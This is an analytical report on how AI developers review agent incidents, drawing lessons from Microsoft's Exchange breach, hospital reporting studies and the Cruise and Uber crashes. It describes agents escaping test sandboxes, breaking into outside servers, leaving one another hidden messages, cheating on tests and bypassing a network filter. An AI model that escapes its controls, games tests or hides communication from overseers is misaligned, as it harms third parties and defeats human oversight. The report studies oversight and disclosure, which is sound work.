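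The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review examined a 2023 break-in at Microsoft Exchange Online, the company's email service. Hackers linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key, created by Microsoft in 2016, that let them forge proof of identity. Microsoft missed the intrusion. The State Department, one of its customers, found the first evidence because it paid extra for detailed logs and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access. Many other victims couldn't have found that evidence in their own logs.

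In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key. According to Microsoft, a computer had crashed in 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, including the key, in a file that the hackers later found. But Microsoft had no such file. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. In its report, published three weeks later, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. The board still could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

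The board achieved this without a subpoena, mainly by repeating its question until Microsoft answered. This is encouraging for voluntary reviews, though Microsoft may have been unusually easy to persuade because it sells a lot of software to the government, whose officials sat on the board. A developer with few government customers would have had less to lose by refusing.

Mixed membership gave the board expertise but also created conflicts of interest. Heather Adkins, the executive who defended Google's handling of the Gemini case, was the board's deputy chair. Another member took over that role for the review of Microsoft, one of Google's main rivals. The same approach would be harder in AI, where expertise is concentrated in a few companies. An AI board that wanted to examine Irregular's tests would have had to exclude anyone from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

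When the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, it cut short their investigation into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The government doesn't appear to have set up a successor.

### A public hearing in Australia

In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary hearing considered OpenAI's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing brings several organisations' evidence together by having politicians question witnesses, usually in public, and recording the answers in an official transcript. In a joint technical review, the participants instead work through logs in private and decide together what to publish.

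Australian parliamentary committees can have the power to summon witnesses and demand documents, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. The law also protects witnesses from having their testimony used against them in court. The committees' powers are much less useful when employees live abroad, as most of OpenAI's do.

A hearing works best for questions about decisions and duties, such as when a company learned of an incident, whom it told, and why the people affected had to wait. The same committee can question both the company and the officials responsible for the portal, and anyone can later compare their answers. A hearing is a poor way to work out why an agent took a particular step. Committee members have limited time for each witness, and witnesses speaking on the record have good reason to avoid speculation, even though an engineer's best guess may be what a technical review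 needs most. Ideally, the committee would have a joint technical timeline before calling witnesses.

### The price of speed

Anthropic published its report one week after starting its search. This speed let the affected organisations start repairs and alerted other developers to check their own tests, but it also led Anthropic to claim too much about what its models believed. The company later explained that its wish to disclose quickly had constrained the analysis, and it took nearly six weeks to publish a correction. Reporting what the models did and leaving their motives open would have been just as fast and more accurate.

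Groups may also agree too early. In July and August, Anthropic and Irregular both emphasised the test set-up, and Semafor reported that the developers it covered blamed a misconfiguration. There was good evidence for this, but it was also the most comfortable explanation for everyone involved, because Irregular could fix a setting and the developers didn't have to conclude that something was wrong with their models. Once several organisations have published the same explanation, any of them would find it awkward to reopen the question. As in a debrief, each party should write down its own account before the first joint meeting. The group can also ask one member to argue for a different cause.

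The participants are rarely equals. Irregular depends on AI companies for business, and it timed its post around their disclosures. It also wrote that it had no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. The Record points out that "customer" here means the AI companies. The term doesn't cover the organisations their models attacked, which never agreed to take part in a test.

Dana's dental clinic would be in a similar position. It has perhaps one part-time technician, while the AI company has a security team, lawyers and the only copy of the agent's transcript, so the clinic would depend on the company to explain the break-in. The company could pay for an adviser the clinic chooses, and the parties could agree from the start that any of them may publish a dissent. Otherwise the clinic may accept an account it cannot check.

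## Confidentiality, legal risk and competition

The dental clinic could check the AI company's account if the company sent it the agent's full transcript. The company's lawyers would probably object, because the transcript may contain other people's data, describe an unfixed flaw, or show a rival how the company builds its tests. It would also help the clinic sue the company. A company can give all four reasons together, but the last one protects only the company.

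### Which secrets deserve protection

Personal data is a good reason to cut material from a review but not to delay it, because an editor can take out patients' names in an afternoon and publish the rest.

Unfixed security flaws are a reason to delay publishing details that would help attackers. Wei and Heim note that this risk makes security flaws harder to share than other safety hazards. After OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in JFrog's software, OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it check the patches. Once users have had time to install the fix, this reason for delay no longer applies. Google's security researchers, for example, usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish.

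Trade secrets are a reason to summarise findings. A developer shouldn't have to publish its training methods because an agent misbehaved, but most contributing factors, such as a shortened address in an alert, have no commercial value to a rival. Disclosure is harder when training itself contributed, but Anthropic explained that it had left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training and did not publish the exercises themselves.

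A company's remaining reasons for withholding details of an incident concern lawsuits, regulators, reputation and the share price. It is entitled to defend itself and to take legal advice in private. It may also fear that an early statement will turn out to be wrong, though it can say what it doesn't know yet. But withholding details for these reasons mostly protects the company from the consequences of what it did. If an incident is bad enough to move the share price, investors have a good claim to hear about it.

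A rough test of a reason for withholding information from a review is whether it would still apply if the incident had made the company look good. Patients' names and details of an unfixed flaw would still have to be removed. Withholding an engineer's decision to ignore an alert would fail the test, because the company would not have kept her decision secret if she had stopped the run.

Outsiders often can't apply this test because they don't know why a company left something out. In its August report, OpenAI calls one affected platform "Organization 1" and doesn't explain why. The platform may have asked for anonymity, which would be reasonable. Companies could avoid this uncertainty by giving a reason for each omission and, for unfixed flaws, a date when they will publish the missing details.

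### How legal privilege shapes a review

Legal privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers, and work done for them, out of court and away from opponents. American law has two main versions. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and it extends to experts a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the clinic's lawyer could still ask Dana under oath when she saw the alert, but might not get an expert's memo on why the alert misled her.

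A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to run its review through a law firm. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), the best study of what happens when companies do this, draws on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with computer break-ins.

None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". The lawyers became more cautious after courts ordered Capital One, a bank, and Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, to hand over investigators' reports on their data breaches. One lawyer used to get written reports in about 75% of cases and now gets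 them in fewer than 25%.

When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help shape it. One lawyer tells investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to describe a particular server as vulnerable.

Recommendations worry lawyers even more. One lawyer imagined a report that recommends nine fixes, of which the client makes three. If one of the other six would have stopped a later break-in, the report becomes evidence that the client knew about the problem. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, but that doesn't help a company that never made the repair. The lawyer's safest course is to have the investigators give their advice orally.

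For Dana's employer, that could mean an investigator telling two managers over the phone to add a "pause" button. If one manager leaves and the other forgets, the next engineer on call will still have only the original two buttons. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff also use written recommendations to get funding from senior managers, and that lawyers who pass on the advice sometimes garble it. Many of the lawyers thought oral advice was good enough, though several disagreed.

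The practice also distorts the written record. Lawyers were readier to ask for a report when the client's defences had been strong, and less ready when they had been terrible. **The companies with the most to learn were therefore the least likely to have anything in writing.**

Legal privilege also affects who investigates. Lawyers often prefer a security firm that has never worked for the client, because a court is more likely to accept that such a firm was hired for legal purposes. The new firm then has to learn the client's systems during the emergency. But a firm that had set up the defences would have a reason to play down their failure.

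The study's interviews can't establish how common each practice is, and the researchers didn't speak to companies' in-house general counsels. The interviews show that fear of lawsuits changes what people write down, but not that the affected companies suffer more break-ins later. Still, the lawyers were describing their own habits and had little reason to exaggerate them.

Privilege is a particular problem for joint reviews, because a company can lose it by showing the material to an outsider. Lawyers therefore often refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police. Congress has made some exceptions. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information preserved privilege for material given to certain information-sharing organisations, and a 2022 law does the same for the reports it requires from operators of critical infrastructure. Courts also let parties with a common interest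 share privileged material, but Dana's employer and the clinic would struggle to rely on this because the clinic might sue. The employer may have to choose between explaining the break-in fully to the clinic and keeping its analysis out of court.

OpenAI writes that outside counsel and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike, were key partners in its response to the Hugging Face incident. This arrangement doesn't show that lawyers limited what the experts wrote or kept findings from OpenAI's engineers.

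### Three laws that protect candour

Privilege protects a review only as a by-product of protecting legal advice. Legislators can also protect safety work directly, and US legislators have done so in several ways. The table compares NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, and the law that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits.

| | NASA's reporting system | Patient Safety Act | NTSB reports |
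|---|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | The person who reports. The aviation regulator can't use the report to punish anyone, and generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days | Analysis that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation and sends to it. Courts can't normally order its release | The board's own report, including its finding of probable cause. Nobody can use it as evidence in a suit for damages |
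| What it doesn't protect | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, or evidence that the regulator finds elsewhere | Medical records, and other information that the hospital keeps separately | Investigators' factual reports, and the evidence they contain |
| Who bears the cost | The regulator, which gives up some penalties, and researchers, who can't go back to the reporter after NASA removes the name | Injured patients, who may never see the hospital's explanation of its error | Injured people and their families, who must pay their own experts to prove the cause |

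NASA's reporting system protects individuals from a regulator. That matters to a pilot, who could lose her licence, but Dana has no licence and is more worried about her employer. An AI version would also need a host that, like NASA, can't punish the people who report.

The Patient Safety Act comes closest to what an AI developer would want, because it protects an organisation's own analysis whether or not a lawyer asked for it. The limits of that protection have been disputed. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold medical error reports that state law required it to make. A developer required to report an incident to California might face the same argument if it tried to shield that report under a similar law.

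The NTSB rule is the narrowest of the three. It protects a public body's conclusions but leaves most of the evidence available. The law also bars NTSB staff from giving opinions in such suits, so that investigators don't become witnesses for one side.

### What victims lose

Suppose the clinic does sue, and a new law lets the AI company keep its review secret. The clinic would lose access to the best available explanation of why the alert failed, written by the people most able to understand it. A negligent company might escape liability, leaving the people it harmed without compensation while everyone else benefits from the safety lessons.

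The usual reply is that the law should protect a company's analysis from disclosure, but not the facts. The clinic could still obtain the logs, the transcript and the alert as it appeared on Dana's phone, and could still question Dana. It would lose access to the company's opinion about what those facts meant. In practice it may lose less than that because, if the interviews on privilege are a guide, a company without this protection might never write its analysis down.

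This is a good reply for hospitals, where a patient's expert can read the medical record and form a view, but AI records can be harder to interpret. METR needed a large amount of free computing credit to read the Hugging Face transcripts. A clinic with one part-time technician couldn't do anything similar, so access to the facts would be of little use to it.

Reruns also make it harder to separate facts from analysis. If the company runs its model 100 times and finds that the agent breaks in whenever the instructions omit a list of permitted targets, that finding could count as a fact or as part of the review. The clinic can't repeat the experiment, because only the company has the model. A fair law would treat the results as facts and require the company to preserve the model, while shielding what its engineers said to one another about the results.

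Schwarcz and colleagues propose a bargain along these lines for computer break-ins. Material from the incident response would stay confidential whether or not lawyers were involved, but the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write down all nine fixes, and victims would get evidence without having to fight for it. Victims need both parts of the bargain, because with confidentiality alone a company could write a frank review and then shelve it.

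### Why rivals keep quiet

Even a developer that is safe from lawsuits has a reason to say little, because its competitors will read whatever it publishes. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each had an incident. Each gains 3 from learning about the other's incident, because this helps it avoid the same mistake. Each loses 2 by disclosing its own, through bad press, lost customers and hints about how its systems work. In each cell, Alder's result comes first.

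| | Birch discloses | Birch keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Alder discloses | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Alder keeps quiet | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Birch discloses, Alder gets 3 by keeping quiet and 1 by disclosing. If Birch keeps quiet, Alder gets 0 by also keeping quiet and loses 2 by disclosing. Alder therefore does better by keeping quiet whatever Birch does. Birch faces the same choice, so both keep quiet and get 0, although each would get 1 if both disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The loss grows with the number of developers. If five developers all disclosed, each would get 10 (four lessons worth 3, minus the cost of 2), yet each could still gain 2 by keeping its own incident to itself. The table also leaves out the benefits of safer agents to the clinic and others.

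Developers sometimes disclose incidents, because candour can win trust and a company may expect someone else to reveal the incident first. Hugging Face had announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not safely have stayed silent for long. The table fits near misses best, because outsiders usually have no way to discover them.

The remedies work by changing these numbers.

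**Equal duties.** A law that requires every developer to disclose can make disclosure the better choice if the penalty for silence, multiplied by the chance of discovery, exceeds 2. If regulators discover one hidden incident in four, the penalty must exceed 8. For near misses, the chance of discovery may be far lower. Equal duties also reduce the embarrassment of disclosing, because customers learn little from one company's report when all its rivals file them too. But a duty covers only the incidents that the law defines and the companies it can reach, and most current laws leave out near misses.

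Suppose that removing names from the findings halves the harm a developer suffers by disclosing, to 1, but also removes some useful detail, so that each lesson is worth 2. If both developers disclose, each still gets 1. Each would still do better by keeping quiet and reading the other's report. Anonymity reduces the harm from disclosure but doesn't give anyone a reason to go first. Anonymity is also hard to achieve among a handful of large developers. Anyone in the industry could identify a company whose agents had built a message board inside a package server.

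**A trusted intermediary.** A neutral body could give the pooled lessons only to developers that contribute. If Birch contributes, Alder then gets 1 for joining in and 0 for staying out. A similar incentive helps the NTSB, since companies take part in its investigations partly to get the information they produce, according to Wei and Heim. The intermediary can protect whoever goes first by keeping each submission sealed until the others have arrived. However, it can't easily tell a developer that had only one minor incident from one that reported a minor incident and hid three bad ones.

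It makes more sense to give the warning immediately and hold back the details that need protection than to delay the whole disclosure. After six months, the harm from disclosure might be only 0.5, because the flaws may be fixed and the press may have lost interest. But the lesson may be worth only 1 by then, because rivals have already made the same mistake. Anthropic's look-back search began within days of OpenAI's first notice, so a six-month delay at OpenAI could have left the evidence of Claude's break-ins unread until January.

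### What developers share now

The main intermediary for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The announcement, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

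- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or the ability to act autonomously

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, testing models and preparing for incidents. This should make disclosure less risky, since a rival that receives a description of a model's weakness isn't supposed to use it to win customers. The limit may be difficult to enforce, because engineers will still remember what they learned when they move to other projects.

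Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of attacks on safeguards and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says these exchanges have led to concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how much each member contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether some mostly read what others send.

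The categories suit technical findings better than the results of a full review. A developer could report, as a capability of concern, that its agents had learned to leave one another messages, but no category obviously covers the fact that on-call staff had seen the messages and let the run continue. All four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests belong to the Forum, but Irregular and Hugging Face, which held much of the other evidence, do not.

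The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to report near misses mainly through voluntary channels like its own, and warns that they will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. This position suits its members, who would have to comply with any wider duty, but the concern is reasonable given how lawyers behave after computer break-ins. Legislators could address it by ensuring that sharing an incident neither creates a duty to report it nor removes an existing one.

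The American government has also set up a centre, though for a different purpose. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, through which AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities coordinate their work on software flaws. AI models now find many such flaws, and the White House wants to stop organisations from duplicating work on them. Gold Eagle could help a company learn that its package server needs a patch, but explaining why agents attacked the server is outside its purpose.

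A proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would come closer to a shared post-incident review. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, published the draft on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt warnings to affected organisations, and joint reviews that cover human operations as well as models and software. No single company would control the findings. These are the right features, but the draft relies on companies to come forward, so it faces the problem in the table above.

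### Where METR's 44 incidents came from

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows how much a trusted intermediary can collect in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and METR ended up with 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. It would be easy to assume that the four companies had opened their files. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the actual sources:

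| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that the companies had shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards, which describe its models' behaviour and risks | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the exercise, anonymously | 2 |

The companies' confidential contributions made up less than 5% of the collection. The companies also gave METR the models in which it found its 18 cases. METR had found more than 100 instances of cheating when it tested those models, and it picked the ones that looked most interesting. For the public cases, METR had an AI agent search documents and kept every incident described in enough detail.

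Finding only two doesn't prove that the companies were hiding others, since some of their worst known cases may already have been public. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

Publishing detailed accounts of incidents can also damage a developer's reputation. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 involve Anthropic's models and none comes from Google or Meta. The count mainly reflects which company published detailed descriptions, but a careless reader might conclude that Claude is by far the worst-behaved model. If customers draw that conclusion, Anthropic's rivals have a reason to publish less. METR could reduce this risk by reporting how much each developer had searched and disclosed alongside the number of incidents.

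METR kept the companies in the two confidential cases anonymous, but as a result readers can't tell whether both cases came from the same developer, or whether that developer has since fixed the problem. Somebody at METR has to know the answer and be able to follow it up.

### Competition law

Rivals that regularly exchange confidential information also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to limit competition. The Frontier Model Forum says its arrangements ensure "antitrust compliance", but it does not describe the safeguards in its announcements.

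Sharing a description of an incident carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise concerns, because the information is usually technical and has little to do with prices. The 2015 law that preserved privilege for shared threat information also exempted companies from antitrust law when they share it. It isn't clear that an exemption written for cyber threats would cover a discussion of why a model didn't follow its instructions.

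The risk grows when a review turns to corrective actions. Suppose Alder and Birch compare incidents, and each decides separately to check its network connections before every test. That should cause no trouble. But if they agree that neither will release a new agent until both have fixed the problem, they have agreed to hold back products, and a customer or a smaller rival could complain. Good intentions may not protect them, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

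Developers can reduce the antitrust risk of discussing incidents with each other by leaving out prices, customers and launch dates, and by having an intermediary write the recommendations so that each company decides alone whether to follow them. If safety requires all of them to delay their launches, a government can order the delay. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from publishing an account of its own incident, so it is a weak excuse for saying nothing.

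## Do reviews find what reports miss, and are the lessons applied?

Reviews take staff time, can help opponents in court and tell rivals about a company's mistakes, so companies need a good reason to hold them. The usual reason is that reviews find what reports miss. That could mean three different things:

1. Other methods find incidents that nobody reported.
2. A review finds causes that are missing from the report of a known incident.
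3. The lessons of a review stop the incident from happening again.

Hospital researchers have strong evidence that many incidents go unreported. The evidence that reviews find extra causes comes mainly from individual cases, and there is very little evidence that reviews prevent similar incidents from happening again.

### Incidents that nobody reported

Nobody can count unreported incidents from the reports alone, so hospital researchers read patients' records, which often show that something went wrong even when no one reported it.

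*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared patient records with incident reports at a large English hospital. Nurses checked each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the records with at least one sign and judged whether an incident had occurred. Finally, the researchers looked up the same patients in the hospital's reporting system.

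In *‘Global Trigger Tool’* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues tested a similar method at three American hospitals that had invested heavily in safety. Reviewers looked for "triggers" in the records, such as an order for an antidote, and investigated each one. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) started with harm that doctors had already found in the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported that harm.

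| | Sari and colleagues | Classen and colleagues | HHS OIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,006 admissions to one hospital, 2004 | 795 patient records from three hospitals, 2004 | 780 Medicare patients, 2008, with answers from 189 hospitals |
| What counted | Harm and near misses | Harm | Harm |
| Total found | 324 | 393 | 293 |
| Found by record review | 303 (94%) | 354 (90%) | All, because the study started from them |
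| Reported by staff | 54 (17%) | 4 (1%) | 40 (14%) |

The English percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods found 33 of the incidents. The reporting system there missed an even larger share of serious cases, picking up six of the 110 admissions in which a patient came to harm.

The 1% figure may be too low. Classen and colleagues also tested an automated search of discharge codes, which found 35 events. The counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event, which would be surprising, or the study credited each event to only one method. If it credited each event to only one, staff may have reported more than four events. But in a closer check at one of the hospitals, staff reports identified none of the patients who had suffered harm.

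Record review also misses incidents. In the English study, the reviewers found only 33 of the 54 incidents that staff had reported (61%), though all 21 they missed were minor. If they found the same share of all incidents, the true total was about 500, and both methods missed about 170 of them. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the reported incidents were typical.

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff reported so few events. For 62% of all the events, administrators thought staff hadn't seen the event as something to report, often because it was a known side effect or nobody had made an obvious mistake. Staff reported every fall but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, and 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers come to see it as normal for agents to probe their limits.

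HHS OIG repeated the study with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals often missed harm because they defined it narrowly. Advisory Board (2025), a healthcare research firm, reports that hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events they answered questions about and that another 16% were unclear, which leaves about 35% that they had caught. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had found in other ways, including record review.

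Very little of this harm reached an outside authority. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that official rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had caught, and that they reported five. Those five notices, covering about 2% of the 266 events, are the closest equivalent to the reports that AI laws require.

None of this shows that debriefs work, because a record reviewer reads hundreds of files to find out whether something went wrong, usually long afterwards and without speaking to anyone, whereas a debrief starts with a known event. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study, notes that record reviewers often can't get more information from the people involved. By contrast, the administrators HHS OIG interviewed valued staff reports mainly because people who were there could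 describe the circumstances and possible causes.

For AI companies, the equivalent of record review is a look-back search, like the one in which Anthropic found break-ins it had overlooked for months. The hospital studies therefore give these companies a good reason to search transcripts regularly, but they don't help decide whether a team should meet to discuss an incident.

### Causes missing from the report

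Incident reports often contain too little information to explain an event. At Ninewells Hospital in Scotland, staff reported 3,142 surgical incidents between 2004 and 2009 and put 81 in the most serious category. According to *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, 31 of those 81 reports lacked vital information. In HHS OIG's 2012 study, 16 of 34 administrators said reports often needed further investigation to be meaningful.

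A review may not supply what a report is missing. To find out, researchers would have to compare a report and a review of the same event. Two crashes involving automated cars nearly allow this comparison.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

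Federal rules required Cruise to send a written report to the road safety regulator within a day. Cruise described the first impact but left out the dragging, which it also omitted from the update due ten days later. Cruise later commissioned two reviews. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the taxi had done.

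Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. In January 2024 it reported that over 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on the day after the crash. Staff had planned to rely on a video to show the officials what happened. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to move out of the road instead of staying where it was.

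The dragging was already known before the review. Quinn Emanuel explained how a company could leave it out of a report to the regulator when 100 people at the company knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, which are causes a company is unlikely to list on a reporting form.

The reviews added less about the technical cause. Cruise had identified the software fault itself by November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars. Its recall notice described the fault two months before Exponent's findings came out.

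A company's own review may also be too lenient. Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise admitted in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the prosecutors could compel evidence. Similarly, Microsoft corrected its own mistaken account only after the Cyber Safety Review Board pressed it.

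The other crash killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle hit her while driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's preliminary report, published two months later, already included some of the engineering findings. The car's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving.

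In its final report, in November 2019, the NTSB found that the operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, then looked at why Uber had relied so heavily on one person's attention:

- Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.
- It filmed its operators but rarely checked whether they were watching the road.
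- Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.
- Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path.

The NTSB's findings pointed to changes in how Uber ran its tests, including a proper system for managing safety. "Operator distracted" would have been an accurate entry on an incident form, but a more careful replacement would still have been alone in the car, working for a company that seldom checked on its operators.

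Neither case is a clean test. Uber had no formal report to compare with the review, because federal regulators didn't require crash reports for automated cars until 2021. The comparison is between an early account and a later one by the same investigator, and the extra 18 months may explain much of the difference. Extra time may also explain much of the difference in the Hugging Face attack, where the fullest accounts came last. These cases show that reviews can find causes that early accounts leave out, but they don't show how often this happens, because few people write about a review that found nothing new.

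### Weak fixes and repeated events

In HHS OIG's 2012 study, staff reported 40 of the 293 events. The hospitals investigated 28 of those 40, and five led to a change in policy. Not every event calls for a new policy, but the hospitals could hardly learn from events they didn't investigate. In the later study, hospitals investigated 17 of 48 events for which HHS OIG had enough information, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

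When hospitals do investigate a serious event, they often use root cause analysis, which combines interviews, documents and group discussion to identify contributing factors. Researchers commonly grade the resulting recommendations by how little they depend on people being careful. Strong actions change the equipment or make the mistake hard to make. Checklists and extra staff usually count as medium, while training, reminders and new written policies count as weak. At Dana's company, making test runs stop automatically when nobody answers an alert would be a strong action, while emailing engineers to ask them to read alerts more carefully would be a weak one.

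Many hospital recommendations are weak. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined eight years of analyses at an American academic hospital. The most common of the 731 proposed solutions were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%). *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded 760 recommendations from public hospitals in Hong Kong and rated 82% as weak and 2% as strong. Australian hospitals did somewhat better. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) rated 48% of their 1,137 recommendations as weak and 8% as strong.

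Weak actions are tempting because the review team can usually carry them out itself. It can organise a training session next week, but it may need another department's money to replace a machine. The review method can also contribute. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally and colleagues, 2016) argues that the method's name encourages people to look for one cause, and that timelines and the five whys tend to produce a simple story. It describes a real hospital that failed to learn from an incident despite analysing it.

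Kellogg and colleagues found that several types of event recurred during the eight years they studied, despite repeated analyses. That is discouraging, though events of the same type can have different causes. A surgical team may leave a sponge inside a patient because someone miscounted or because the count took place before the surgeon had finished, and a fix for the first problem wouldn't prevent the second.

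The grades are also predictions of how well a recommendation will work. A study that counts strong recommendations hasn't measured how many repeats they prevented, even if it is reasonable to expect a physical barrier to prevent more mistakes than a reminder. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* notes that researchers haven't rigorously studied whether root cause analysis works. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, published in July 2026, nearly a decade after Kellogg's paper, still describes the method's ability to prevent repeats as an open question.

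Software companies have produced many postmortems but little evidence of their effect. An appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) analyses a sample of thousands of postmortems covering seven years. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes triggered 31%. Google can use these figures to decide where to add checks, and no single postmortem could have provided them. However, the analysis doesn't show whether services that held postmortems had fewer outages afterwards. No published study seems to have compared similar software teams with and without postmortems. There is better evidence for debriefs, but it is mostly about how well people perform in simulations.

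### OpenAI's plan and the September incident

OpenAI published a plan of action with its technical report of 26 August 2026. The table lists some of the plan's main measures beside contributing factors in the Hugging Face attack.

| Contributing factor | Planned change | Status in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system; two independent layers of controls | Partly in place, with more restrictions to come |
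| Staff let a run continue after an alert | If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity | Set out as current policy; a tool to stop runs when nobody responds is in development |
| Leaders responsible for security didn't know about the message board | Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can pause or restart tests | In development |
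| Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings | More checks for such behaviour during training, with set thresholds for stepping in | Being expanded |
| Agents faced tasks that no model had ever solved | No specific change | None given |

This plan is strong by the standards of hospital reviews, because much of it consists of barriers and automatic monitoring and hardly any depends on reminding staff to be careful. The 30-minute rule would probably have changed what happened on 27 June, because the responders knew that the alert was real and the rule would have required them to pause the run.

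The plan also has gaps. OpenAI doesn't commit to removing the tasks that no model had solved, or to giving agents an accepted way to abandon them. It promises to train models to be more honest about their failures, which may help. The plan names no individual owners and gives no deadlines. It lists several things that OpenAI "is developing" or "will" do under the heading "Changes made". An outsider therefore couldn't tell in September which measures should already have been working.

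On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the plan, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that the company then decided to pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

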